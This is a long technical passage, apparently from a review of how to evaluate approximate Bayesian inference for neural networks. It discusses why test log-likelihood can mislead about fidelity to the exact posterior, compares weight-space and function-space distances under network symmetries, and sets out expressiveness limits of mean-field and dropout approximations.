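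On the second task, the scores track fidelity better, but not perfectly. Stochastic-gradient HMC scored slightly above HMC even though it overestimated the uncertainty. The alpha-divergence method beat the ensemble on log-likelihood even though it fit poorly and its intervals were more than four times as wide. HMC's 95 per cent intervals covered only 86 per cent of the outcomes, so even the "matched" model did not meet the ideal condition, q* = p.

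The classification tasks showed the same pattern. With two well-separated clouds of points, every method had perfect accuracy, and log-likelihoods ranged from −0.03 to 0.00. HMC scored −0.02, below several methods that underestimated uncertainty relative to HMC. In a harder version, Yao and colleagues removed half of each cloud from the training data but not the test data. HMC and stochastic-gradient HMC then had the best log-likelihoods, −0.34 and −0.33. The matrix-variate Gaussian method had the highest accuracy, 86 per cent, but the worst log-likelihood, −2.36.

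These problems are small, and Yao and colleagues compared the predictive distributions with HMC's only by plotting them. The differences in the gap are large enough that this doesn't matter much, but ranking the methods' fidelity more finely would require computing a distance from HMC's predictive distribution.

### A better score with the opposite conclusion

Deshpande and colleagues, in work first posted in 2022, used linear regression, where the posterior has an exact formula, so there was no doubt about the reference. The noise in their data varied with the input, but they modeled it as constant. As they made an approximation to the posterior more and more diffuse, the test log-likelihood rose.

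The exact 95 per cent interval for the slope is 0.63 to 1.07. The diffuse approximation, which has the better score, gives an interval of −0.29 to 1.99. An analyst with the exact posterior would conclude that the output rises with the input, but one who picked the approximation by its score could not rule out a zero or negative slope.

Deshpande and colleagues also tested a method in common use, since nobody would widen a posterior like this on purpose. Stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian (SWAG) fits a Gaussian to the weights that stochastic gradient descent passes through late in training. In another misspecified regression, SWAG gave a better test log-likelihood than the exact posterior. But its interval for a coefficient, −4.46 to 0.74, was about 30 times as wide as the exact interval of −1.96 to −1.79 and again included zero.

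### A correct model does not rule it out

Deshpande and colleagues found the same reversal in a correctly specified regression with ten training observations. With so few observations, the exact posterior predictive still includes a lot of uncertainty about the parameters, while the actual outcomes all come from a single parameter setting. An approximation can therefore, by chance, be closer to the data distribution than the exact predictive is.

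In the first section's one-weight example, the fast approximation ignores all uncertainty about the slope. At x = 3, it still has a better expected log-likelihood than the exact posterior whenever the true slope is within about 0.2 of the estimate, 0.8. The posterior gives this a probability of 34 per cent. The approximation's advantage is at most 0.6 nats per observation, but averaged over the posterior for the slope, it loses by 2.5 nats.

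If the true parameters come from the prior and the data from the model, no prediction has a better expected log-likelihood, averaged over parameters and training sets, than the exact posterior's. In *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026) trace the optimality of Bayesian predictions under a correct model to Aitchison (1975), and note that it no longer holds in general when the model is misspecified.

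The statistician Yuling Yao gave an apparent counterexample in the blog post *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* (2020). Yao simulated linear regressions with 100 observations and 20 coefficients, and described the model as correctly specified. An automated form of variational inference had a higher log predictive density on test data than the exact posterior, even when averaged over many simulated datasets. If the coefficients had come from the prior, the exact posterior should have scored at least as well on average. A reader similarly commented on a related example that the model is arguably misspecified when the true coefficients do not come from the prior. Yao thought the approximation did better because its narrowness acted like a stronger prior.

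### If prediction is all that matters

A user who only wants good predictions on data like the test data can reply that none of this is a problem. In the opening example, the faulty algorithm's predictions match the data distribution perfectly, so this user has no reason to prefer the exact posterior's predictions. Deshpande and colleagues accept that test log-likelihood is the right criterion when the goal is a predictive distribution close to the data distribution in KL divergence.

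In *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) choose the distribution over parameters by the score of its averaged prediction, with a penalty for moving away from the prior. When the model is correct, the result behaves much like an ordinary posterior. They prove that, under certain regularity conditions and given enough data, it predicts better than the ordinary posterior for many kinds of wrong model.

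In the opening example, their method would settle on a variance of 0.7 for θ as the data accumulate. The exact posterior would instead narrow to a single value, leaving its predictive variance at 1 and its expected log-likelihood permanently 0.085 nats below the best possible. Their distribution gives each parameter value a weight that reflects the share of the data which that value describes best, and they do not present it as an approximation to the ordinary posterior. The variance of 0.7 therefore describes the spread of the outcomes rather than our uncertainty about the mean.

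The reply is sound as long as the test data resemble the data people will use the model on. In Deshpande and colleagues' regression, uncertainty about the slope adds a standard deviation of about 1.1 to the prediction at x = 10 under the exact posterior, and 5.8 under the diffuse approximation. The extra width made up for badly modelled noise near the test inputs, but it grows in proportion to the input whether or not the noise does.

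Which prediction looks better can also depend on the choice of score. In the opening example, a prediction with a mean 0.2 too high and a variance of 1.74 has an expected log-likelihood of −1.696, which is higher than the exact posterior predictive's. The exact posterior predictive has the lower root-mean-square error because its mean is correct. On real tasks, *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) found that a version of the Laplace approximation did well on log-likelihood but considerably worse on calibration error.

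The examples show that a higher test log-likelihood doesn't imply a more accurate approximation of the posterior. They don't show how often the less accurate approximation scores higher, and better sampling often improves prediction. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) compared sampling with approximations that need less computation on regression tasks, using networks of about 700 parameters, and found that sampling gave better predictions and better uncertainty estimates.

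Equal scores also don't imply similar posteriors. Suppose the opening example's model had the right noise variance and 1,000 training observations. The exact posterior variance of θ would be 0.001. If an algorithm reported ten times that variance, its interval for θ would be about three times too wide, but the predictive variance would rise only from 1.001 to 1.01. This would worsen the score by about 0.00002 nats, a difference too small to detect with an ordinary test set.

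*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for posteriors that concentrate around one parameter setting as data accumulate. Raising the likelihood to a power makes such a posterior wider or narrower, but in moderate to large samples it barely changes the predictions. The paper's assumptions do not hold for Bayesian neural networks, and it leaves the question open for them.

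### Measuring the distance to the exact answer

Researchers who work on Gaussian processes can often measure an approximation's fidelity directly instead of inferring it from test scores. The exact posterior has a formula, but the time needed to compute it grows with the cube of the number of training points, so large datasets need approximations. In *Recommendations for Baselines and Benchmarking Approximate Gaussian Processes*, Ober, Artemev and colleagues (2024) recommend that every assessment of such an approximation include a measure of how close it is to the exact posterior, whenever possible.

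A standard cautionary example is FITC (fully independent training conditional), an approximation that summarises the training data with a small set of representative points. FITC can fit noise that varies with the input, even when the original Gaussian process assumes constant noise. It can therefore get better test scores than the exact model even though it approximates that model poorly. Ober and colleagues concede that this could be seen as fixing a bad model, but they add that the extra freedom may also make overfitting more likely, and that users should know about it in either case.

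Bauer, van der Wilk and Rasmussen (2016), in *Understanding Probabilistic Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations*, had shown how far FITC can depart from an exact Gaussian process. On a robotics dataset with 32 input variables, its root-mean-square error was 0.212, close to the 0.209 of an ordinary Gaussian process fitted to part of the data, but its estimate of the noise standard deviation was 0.004, compared with 0.196 for the ordinary process. In another test, they started FITC at the exact solution for 100 data points. Further training moved it away because a different solution scored better on its training objective, while a variational approximation started at the same point stayed there.

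For the variational method, we can bound the distance to the exact posterior without computing that posterior. Variational inference maximises a lower bound on ln p(D), the log of the denominator in Bayes' rule. The gap between ln p(D) and this bound is exactly KL(q ‖ posterior), where q is the approximate posterior. Gaussian processes also have a computable upper bound on ln p(D), so the KL divergence can't be larger than the difference between the two bounds. In Ober and colleagues' example with 200 data points, the bounds met once the approximation had somewhat more than 16 representative points, which proved it nearly exact for the chosen model settings. Across their real benchmark datasets, they often saw no clear correlation between approximating the exact process well and predicting well. They still advise reporting predictive scores, since prediction is usually the task and poor approximations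 often predict poorly.

*Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar calculation to separate the two sources of error in small neural networks. The experiment draws a function from the network's own prior, adds Gaussian noise to its outputs, and compares variational methods by the gap between ln p(D) and each method's lower bound. The comparison doesn't use test scores, and a bad prior can't distort it because the data come from the model.

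When neither the exact posterior nor ln p(D) is available, a tester can examine the ratio p(D, θ)/q(θ) at parameter values θ drawn from the approximation. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, fit a standard curve to the largest of these ratios and use its shape parameter, k̂, as a warning. A value above 0.7 means a few draws have very large ratios, typically because the approximation gives too little probability to regions where the posterior puts a lot. Yuling Yao's regression had a large k̂ despite its good predictive score.

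The diagnostic is much less sensitive to an approximation that is too wide. In the opening example, the ratio never exceeds 2.6 times its average, so k̂ would not reveal the faulty posterior. The tester can still correct the error by weighting each draw of θ by its ratio. The weighted draws follow the exact posterior and the predictive variance returns to 1.1, but the test log-likelihood gets worse.

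## Should two posteriors be compared by their weights or by their predictions?

Two posteriors should be compared by their predictions if the aim is to check whether those predictions can be trusted. Two distributions over a network's weights can be very far apart and still give identical predictions, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. A small distance between weight distributions guarantees similar predictions, but even a good approximation for a large network can be too far from the posterior for the guarantee to apply.

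### Distances between weight distributions

The usual weight-space measure is the KL divergence from an approximation q(w) to the posterior. Nobody can compute it directly for a neural network, because the posterior's formula contains the unknown p(D). Variational inference gets around this with the lower bound on ln p(D) from the previous section, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO = E_q[ln p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior) = ln p(D) − KL(q ‖ posterior)

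The middle expression can be estimated from samples of q. It increases as q fits the training data better and decreases as q moves away from the prior. Since ln p(D) is the same for every q, the bounds of two approximations differ by exactly as much as their KL divergences from the posterior. The bound therefore ranks approximations by weight-space KL even when ln p(D) is unknown.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of samples, for instance one from a cheap method and one from HMC. Staber and Da Veiga (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, use a version whose square is

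MMD² = 2E‖w − v‖ − E‖w − w′‖ − E‖v − v′‖

where w and w′ are independent draws from one distribution, and v and v′ from the other. It is zero only if draws from different distributions are, on average, no further apart than draws from the same one.

Kernel Stein discrepancy needs no samples from the posterior, only the gradient of its log density, which does not involve p(D). Roughly, the gradient pulls samples toward more probable weights, and for true posterior samples this pull exactly balances their spread. The discrepancy measures the imbalance. It can miss errors in how samples are divided between separate peaks. If a posterior has two well-separated peaks with 90 and 10 per cent of the probability, reversing those shares would barely change the gradient near either peak, so samples with the shares reversed have a discrepancy close to zero.

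### Many weight settings for one function

Consider a network with one input and 50 hidden units:

f(x) = c + Σⱼ vⱼ tanh(uⱼx + bⱼ)

Reordering the 50 units doesn't change the function, which gives 50! equivalent arrangements. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of uⱼ, bⱼ and vⱼ together for any unit doesn't change it either, which gives another factor of 2⁵⁰. Each function therefore has 50! × 2⁵⁰ weight settings, or about 3.4 × 10⁷⁹, except in special cases such as two identical units. For 128 units, Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023) give the number as 1.31 × 10²⁵⁴ in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*.

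The likelihood depends only on the function, and the usual Gaussian prior, with mean zero and equal variances, gives equivalent weight settings equal probability. The posterior therefore consists of identical copies. Wiese and colleagues show that one copy is enough to obtain the full posterior predictive, apart from boundary cases of negligible size. In one of their experiments, the network had about 2.6 × 10⁵⁴ equivalent settings per function, but the predictive distribution had settled after 1,274 samples, each from a separate chain.

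Suppose that an approximation covers one of the 3.4 × 10⁷⁹ copies exactly and gives the others no probability. Wherever it puts any probability, its density is 3.4 × 10⁷⁹ times the posterior's, so the divergence is the logarithm of that number:

KL(q ‖ posterior) = ln(50!) + 50 ln 2 = 148.5 + 34.7 ≈ 183 nats

The divergence in the other direction is infinite, and the total variation distance is very close to its maximum of 1. Yet the approximation makes the same predictions as the exact posterior for every input.

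Another approximation covers all the copies but makes the output bias c too high by 0.4. If c is independent of the other weights under the posterior and has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 0.1, the divergence is 0.4²/(2 × 0.1²) = 8 nats. Every prediction is off by 0.4, yet the ELBO is 175 nats higher than for the one-copy approximation, whose predictions are exact.

Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024) prove in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* that averaging an approximate posterior over all reorderings of the hidden units leaves its distribution over functions unchanged but raises the ELBO. The increase equals the mutual information between the weights and the choice of reordering. If the reordered copies don't overlap, this is the logarithm of the number of copies.

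Symmetry can also lead variational inference to worse predictions. When Gelberg and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to two equal peaks, it settled midway between them unless they were more than about five standard deviations apart. The weights midway between those of two equivalent networks usually compute a different function. Gelberg and colleagues' smallest example is the network ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It fits the curve α|x| perfectly with weights (α, −α) or (−α, α), but at the midpoint, (0, 0), it outputs zero everywhere.

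For α = 0.2, training with the averaged distribution's ELBO lowered the mean squared test error from 0.18 to 0.12, although results varied by more than that between runs. The method with the larger error had a slightly better ordinary ELBO (−0.042 against −0.043) but a worse ELBO for the averaged distribution (−0.031 against −0.019). The benefit was small on a real task, classifying the handwritten digits in MNIST, where the accuracy of a network with 30 hidden units rose from 95.43 to 95.55 per cent. *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (2022) derives the extra divergence caused by symmetry in a linear model and shows that it can keep variational inference from reaching the best fit.

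### What a small weight distance guarantees

Processing two random quantities in the same way can't make their distributions easier to tell apart. This is the data-processing inequality, and Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*, apply it to the step from weights to functions. If q and the posterior belong to the same network, the divergence between their distributions over functions can't exceed the divergence between their distributions over weights. The reason is that the weight-space divergence splits into two parts:

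KL(weights) = KL(functions) + average KL(weights given the function)

The last term is never negative. For the one-copy approximation, it accounts for all 183 nats. If every function has only one weight setting, as in the one-weight linear example, the term is zero, so the two divergences are equal.

The same inequality also applies when going from functions to outcomes, so a small weight-space divergence guarantees predictions close to the exact ones at every input. Predictions can also be close when the weight-space divergence is large, even in a model without symmetries. In the linear example, the fast approximation treats the slope as certain, which makes its weight-space divergence infinite. But at x = 0.5 its prediction is only 0.009 nats from the exact one, because most of the variance there comes from noise.

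Pinsker's inequality converts a divergence into a limit on errors in probabilities:

total variation ≤ √(KL / 2)

Pinsker's inequality guarantees that if the KL divergence is 0.02 nats, no event's predicted probability is wrong by more than 0.1. From 2 nats upwards it gives no useful limit, because its bound is at least 1 and total variation never exceeds 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality instead bounds total variation by √(1 − e^(−KL)), which is always below 1 but already allows an error of 0.93 at 2 nats.

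The divergence between two posteriors over a large network's weights easily exceeds 2 nats, because the divergences of independent weights add up. Suppose a posterior has a million independent Gaussian weights, and an approximation gets every mean right but makes every variance 1 per cent too large. Each weight contributes only 0.000025 nats, but the total is 25 nats, which makes Pinsker's limit 3.5, too large to be useful. In a linear model, this error would raise the predictive variance due to the weights by just 1 per cent.

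### Removing the symmetries before comparing

One remedy is to reorder each network's hidden units to match a reference network as closely as possible. Xiao, Liu and Bamler (2024) did this in *A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry* for 1,000 HMC samples of an MNIST classifier with 512 hidden units. They summarised the samples by the mean and variance of each weight, then drew new networks from the resulting Gaussian.

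| Source of the networks | Accuracy | Total variation from HMC's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| HMC samples | 98.4% | 0 |
| Gaussian fitted to unaligned HMC samples | 11.1% | 0.864 |
| Gaussian fitted to aligned HMC samples | 82.3% | 0.657 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 98.1% | 0.024 |

Without alignment, the Gaussian summary is about as accurate as guessing among ten digits. Alignment helps a lot, but the aligned Gaussian still predicts very differently from the samples it summarises. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the matching algorithm works poorly on networks whose losses differ. Another possible cause is that the Gaussian treats all the weights as independent.

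ReLU networks have another symmetry. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Infinitely many weight settings therefore give the same function, but a Gaussian prior makes the settings with smaller weights more probable. In *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) removed both symmetries by rescaling and sorting the units. They then measured the MMD, layer by layer, between several methods' weights and those of 1,000 independently trained networks.

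On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, a mixture of ten Laplace approximations had an MMD of 0.5 before the symmetries were removed, while a mixture of ten dropout models had 4.3. The Laplace mixture was much closer in weight space but far less accurate, at 34 per cent against 65 per cent for dropout. Removing the symmetries reversed the order, with 3.1 for Laplace and 1.8 for dropout. But a mixture of ten SWAG models, also 65 per cent accurate, was then further away than either, at 5.4.

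Laurent and colleagues see a strong connection between the quality of the posterior estimate and epistemic uncertainty, because methods that covered several peaks did better on both. This is limited evidence about Bayesian inference, because their target was a set of independently trained networks, which are not samples from the exact posterior. A deep ensemble is also made of independently trained networks, so its MMD of zero doesn't show that it matches the exact posterior.

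### Distances between functions

Comparing functions makes weight symmetries irrelevant, but a function has a value at every possible input, and a tester can check only some of them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019) prove in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* that the KL divergence between two distributions over functions is the least upper bound of the divergences between the distributions of their values at finite sets of inputs. The divergence on any one test set is therefore only a lower bound on the divergence between the full distributions.

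Sun and colleagues first tried training networks with this divergence by searching for the inputs where it was largest, but the networks generalised poorly. The search tends to pick inputs near the training data, where the data constrain the function most, so nothing makes the network follow the prior elsewhere. They switched to a mixture of random training inputs and random points from the region where they wanted predictions.

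A tester also has to choose which inputs to use, and the choice matters because an approximation can be nearly perfect at one input and far off at another, as in the linear example. A reported distance between predictions therefore means little unless the reader knows which inputs were used.

The function-space divergence can also be infinite for distributions that look the same. Burt and colleagues prove that it is infinite in both directions between a network with any of the common activation functions and a Gaussian process whose functions can't be described by finitely many parameters. For example, the value of a line through the origin at x = 2 is exactly twice its value at x = 1, and such a Gaussian process gives that relationship zero probability. The divergence is therefore infinite even between the 50-unit network and the matching Gaussian process whose predictions were almost indistinguishable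 in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*.

Burt and colleagues show that the function-space divergence can be infinite even between two networks, using ReLU networks with one hidden layer and different widths. With a single input, for example, a 50-unit network's function almost always has 50 kinks and a 51-unit network's has 51, however small the extra kink is. If the two distributions share an architecture, the data-processing inequality guarantees that the function-space divergence is finite whenever the weight-space divergence is, as *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) points out. *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) instead modifies the divergence to keep it finite.

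For checking predictions, it is simpler to add the same Gaussian observation noise to both distributions' function values. The divergence at any finite set of inputs is then finite, provided the function values have finite variance. This compares distributions of outcomes, which is also what fidelity refers to. Total variation between predictive distributions is also always finite.

Training in function space doesn't guarantee a close match to the exact posterior either. Burt and colleagues tested it on Bayesian linear regression with fixed features, where the exact posterior is known and the weight-space and function-space divergences are equal. Replacing the supremum in the function-space divergence with an average over random input sets led to some overfitting. When they added the gradient estimator used by Sun and colleagues, the result moved much further from the exact posterior on Boston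 and Concrete, two of the three real datasets they highlighted.

### Thirteen methods in both spaces

Staber and Da Veiga compared 13 approximate methods with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on synthetic regression problems, using networks with 2,651 to 20,501 parameters. They measured each method's maximum mean discrepancy from the HMC samples in weight space and in function space, and its Stein discrepancy from the posterior itself. They also generated 500 training sets per problem to see how often 95 per cent intervals contained the outcome, since the intervals from a single training set can have the right coverage by chance.

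On the first problem, SWAG had the lowest Stein discrepancy, but even with its best settings its intervals contained only 20 per cent of the outcomes. The Laplace approximation had by far the highest discrepancy, although its mean prediction explained 99 per cent of the variance and its intervals contained 99 per cent of the outcomes. The intervals were too wide, but for most purposes they would be much safer than SWAG's. Staber and Da Veiga conclude that one can't rely on the Stein discrepancy alone, and suggest this may be because it is insensitive to how probability is divided among the posterior's peaks.

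Weight-space MMD was also a poor guide to predictive quality. For stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, a form of stochastic-gradient MCMC, it rose with the step size, even though the largest steps gave the best predictions. Function-space MMD mostly fell as the predictions improved. Deep ensembles came closest to HMC in both spaces.

SWAG was among the three methods closest to HMC by function-space MMD despite its poor coverage, so this measure may penalize overly narrow intervals too little. If the exact distribution of a function value is a Gaussian with standard deviation s, an approximation with the right mean and no uncertainty has a squared MMD of only 0.47s, which is small whenever s is small. A comparison in function space still needs a distance that is sensitive to the errors that matter, such as intervals that are too narrow.

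The study provides limited evidence about fidelity for two reasons. The HMC reference was short, with 100 retained iterations from each of three chains. And coverage measures agreement with the process that generated the data, so even the exact posterior might not reach 95 per cent.

### Independent weights in deep networks

Mean-field variational inference assumes that a network's weights are independent. Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argue in *Liberty or Depth* that this assumption restricts the predictions of deep networks much less than it appears to restrict the posterior over weights. Suppose a network without activation functions multiplies its input by a weight a, and then by b for one output and by c for another. If a, b and c are independent with mean 1 and a has variance 0.25, the coefficients ab and ac are still correlated, with covariance 0.25, because both contain a. Farquhar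 and colleagues show that in linear networks with three layers of weights, independent weights can produce correlations between any two of the network's overall coefficients.

A network with two hidden layers and independent weights can provably match any sufficiently smooth predictive distribution as closely as desired, if the second layer is wide enough. The theorem treats each input separately, and it doesn't show that variational inference will find the right weights. A solution with accurate predictions might have a very low ELBO.

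To see what real posteriors look like, researchers ran HMC on networks with about 1,000 parameters and varying depth. They fitted two Gaussians to samples from a single peak, one with correlations between weights and one without. Leaving out the correlations made the fit much worse in shallow networks, but the difference shrank rapidly with depth. This is direct evidence that deeper networks have peaks where the weights are nearly independent, though it doesn't establish that a Gaussian fits those peaks well or that one peak is enough to represent the posterior.

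For large networks, the evidence comes from test scores, which can't establish that an approximate posterior matches the exact one. On ImageNet, SWAG had the same accuracy with and without correlations between weights, 78.6 per cent for a 161-layer network. Including the correlations lowered the log loss only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.83, but more than halved the calibration error, from 0.046 to 0.020.

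*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* proves a similar theorem about the mean and variance of predictions, but confirms that independent weights are too restrictive in some shallow networks. It also reports that variational inference in deeper networks can still underestimate uncertainty between clusters of data. The two papers are compatible because a good approximation with independent weights can exist even if training doesn't find it.

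### Questions about the weights themselves

Some questions can't be answered from predictions. An analyst who wants to know whether a regression slope is positive needs the posterior for that slope, and the exact and diffuse approximations in the previous section led to opposite conclusions about it. Pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller, can also use the posterior over weights. Xiao and colleagues removed the weights with the largest posterior variances. Taking the variances from aligned HMC samples and the weights' values from a deep ensemble preserved accuracy better than taking both from the same method.

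Posteriors should also be compared by their weights when the question is about solution basins, the regions of weight space where a network fits the training data well. The posterior probability of a basin is the integral of p(D | w) p(w) over the basin, divided by p(D). It depends on the basin's volume and the prior density there, neither of which can be determined from the function the network computes.

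For example, a single ReLU unit with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 1 computes the same function as one with incoming weight 10 and outgoing weight 0.1. The basin around the second setting is ten times narrower along the outgoing weight and ten times wider along the incoming weight. The two basins therefore have the same area, but a standard Gaussian prior makes the density at the second setting smaller by a factor of e⁴⁹. Measuring width in only one direction would be misleading, and so would measuring area without accounting for the prior.

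Anyone comparing basin volumes also has to count equivalent copies consistently. For the 50-unit tanh network, counting one copy of a basin instead of all of them lowers the log volume by 183 nats.

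## What can a small problem with a known answer reveal?

When a problem has one or two inputs and a few dozen data points, a tester can plot a method's uncertainty over the whole input space and see where it differs from the exact answer. The places to look are the gaps between clusters of training data, the region far from all the data, and the points where observations are concentrated.

A Gaussian process gives exact values for each. Suppose that the function has a prior variance of 1 at every input, that its values at x and x′ have covariance exp(−(x − x′)²/2), and that the noise variance is 0.01. All the training data lie at x = −2 and x = 2. The exact variance of the function is then:

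| Input | One observation at each point | Ten observations at each point |
|---|---|---|
| x = 2 (at the data) | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| x = 0 (in the gap) | 0.964 | 0.963 |
| x = 6 (far away) | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The uncertainty is high in the gap between the data points, returns to its prior value far from the data, and shrinks tenfold at the data points when the number of observations there increases tenfold.

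Foong, Burt and colleagues point out in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that exact Bayesian linear regression has a convex variance, which can't peak in a gap between data points. The variance also doesn't return to its prior value far from the data. In the one-weight example, the posterior variance is 0.2x², a fifth of the prior variance however large x is. Intuition about what uncertainty should look like can be wrong, so a tester needs the exact answer for the model in question.

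### Where the exact answer comes from

For a neural network, an exact answer exists in the limit of infinite width. Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = b + Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ(x), where hᵢ(x) is the output of hidden unit i. Let the N output weights be independent, with mean 0 and variance σ²/N. Under the prior, the function's values at x and x′ then have covariance

Var(b) + σ² E[h(x)h(x′)]

As N grows, f(x) becomes a sum of many small independent contributions, so its distribution approaches a Gaussian. The network's prior converges to a Gaussian process, and so does its posterior if the noise is Gaussian. Similar limits hold for deeper networks.

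Without the scaling by 1/N, the prior can be far too wide for normalised data. Foong and colleagues note that if every weight has variance 1, the output of a network with four hidden layers of 50 units has a prior standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin.

HMC samples the posterior of the finite network itself, but it may not have converged. It can be compared with the infinite-width answer, which has no sampling error but describes a slightly different model. The two agree closely for small networks, which is good evidence that both are nearly right.

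When data are simulated, the known answer is the process that generated them, not the exact posterior. Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues, in *Identifying Trust Regions of Bayesian Neural Networks*, warn that even a perfectly trained network may not match that process where data are missing. They used NUTS, a version of HMC, to fit a network to a cubic curve, and still found ranges of inputs where its predictions differed significantly from the test data.

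### Why some shallow networks can't be uncertain in a gap

Foong and colleagues prove that two popular approximations can't represent the extra uncertainty in some gaps. Their theorems concern fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and one output:

f(x) = b + Σᵢ wᵢ ReLU(aᵢ(x))

Here aᵢ(x) is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias. For the first theorem, let all the weights and biases be independent Gaussians, as in mean-field variational inference. Let r be a point on the straight segment between p and q, and suppose that at least one of these conditions holds:

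- The segment passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than both p and q are.
- The segment crosses the plane where one of the inputs is zero, at a right angle, and r is closer to that plane than both p and q are.

Then

Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

In the Gaussian-process example, the exact variance is 0.01 at each data point and 0.96 at x = 0. A shallow network with independent Gaussian weights that matched the variance at the data points could have a variance of at most 0.02 at x = 0.

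The theorem for dropout applies to any segment if dropout disables hidden units but not inputs. Var f(x) is then a convex function of x, so on the segment it can't exceed the larger of its values at the two ends. If dropout also disables inputs, the theorem bounds the variance only at the origin, where it can't exceed the largest variance among any set of points surrounding the origin.

To see why the theorems hold, split the variance according to the first-layer parameters:

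Var f(x) = E[Var(f(x) | first layer)] + Var(E[f(x) | first layer])

Since the output weights are independent, the variance inside the first term is Var(b) + Σᵢ Var(wᵢ) ReLU(aᵢ(x))². Each squared ReLU is convex because it is zero on one side of a boundary and a rising parabola on the other, so the sum is convex too. With dropout, the first layer doesn't vary, so the second term is zero, which completes the proof. With Gaussian weights, the second term is Σᵢ E[wᵢ]² Var(ReLU(aᵢ(x))), which need not be convex. Foong and colleagues show that each unit's variance is still restricted enough for the bound to hold.

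Correlations between weights remove the restriction. For example, the function ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) is a tent with height 1 at x = 0 that falls to zero at −1 and 1. If we multiply it by a random number s with mean 0 and variance 1, the output's variance is 1 at the centre and zero at both ends, which is the shape that a gap requires. The output weights s, −2s and s have variances 1, 4 and 1. If we keep those variances but make the weights independent, the output's variance becomes 0 at −1, 1 at 0 and 8 at 1, so it no longer peaks at the centre.

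These limits apply to every distribution of the given form, so a better optimiser, prior or regulariser cannot remove them. Foong and colleagues confirmed this by training 50-unit networks to match a target variance with a peak in the middle, which neither approximation could fit.

The limits matter only if the exact posterior's uncertainty peaks in the gap. HMC and the infinite-width process both showed such a peak on a problem with two clusters, as the first section described. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, the standard deviation is plotted over a square around the clusters. The scale runs up to about 10 for the infinite-width process and 9 for HMC, but only 1.2 for dropout and 0.4 for mean-field variational inference.

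### What depth changes

The restriction on the variance disappears with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues prove that for any continuous mean function and any continuous non-negative variance function on a closed and bounded region, some such ReLU network matches both as closely as desired. This holds with independent Gaussian weights and with dropout that is not applied to the inputs.

For Gaussian weights, the construction uses two units in the second hidden layer. The earlier weights have almost no variance, so both units are nearly deterministic functions of the input. One outputs g(x), shifted to keep it non-negative, and has an output weight fixed near 1. The other outputs √h(x) and has an output weight with mean 0 and variance 1, so it adds h(x) to the variance and nothing to the mean. The theorem doesn't cover covariances between different inputs. It also fails if dropout disables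 inputs, because the variance then can't be small at two points with very different means, however deep the network is.

Foong and colleagues tested whether training finds such solutions by fitting networks with one to ten hidden layers of 50 units to the two-cluster problem. They divided the standard deviation of the infinite-width process by that of the fitted network at 300 points on a line through both clusters. Mean-field variational inference and dropout were often overconfident by a factor of ten between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at the clusters. Extra layers did not help. A problem with five inputs gave similar results.

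The optimiser could have missed a good solution, so they also started training from a network whose mean and variance already closely matched a reference with a peak in the gap. Maximising the ELBO removed the peak, which means the objective causes at least part of the problem. As the previous section showed, the ELBO can be higher for the approximation with worse predictions.

Farquhar and colleagues had argued that treating weights as independent matters less in deep networks. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) later defended that view. In one of its synthetic problems, mean-field variational inference showed little uncertainty in the gap when the network had one hidden layer of 100 units, but showed some when it had three layers. The paper notes that the deeper networks may not capture this uncertainty as fully as HMC. Deep mean-field networks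 can therefore show uncertainty in the gap, but depth doesn't reliably produce it.

### Does dropout's uncertainty shrink with more data?

Ian Osband argued in 2016 that the spread of dropout predictions need not shrink as data accumulates. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) gave a short proof in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Dropout training minimises the average loss over the data plus a regulariser. Duplicating every example leaves that average unchanged, so the trained weights and the spread of the predictions stay the same too. A system that relies on this spread therefore can't distinguish one copy of a dataset from a thousand.

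The proof assumes that the dropout rate and the regulariser are fixed. Foong and colleagues note that a fixed prior requires the regulariser to weaken as the dataset grows. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) argue that the dropout rate must fall as well. They learn the rate by minimising the average loss plus KL(q ‖ prior)/n, where n is the number of examples. The KL term pushes the rate towards one half, but has less effect as n grows.

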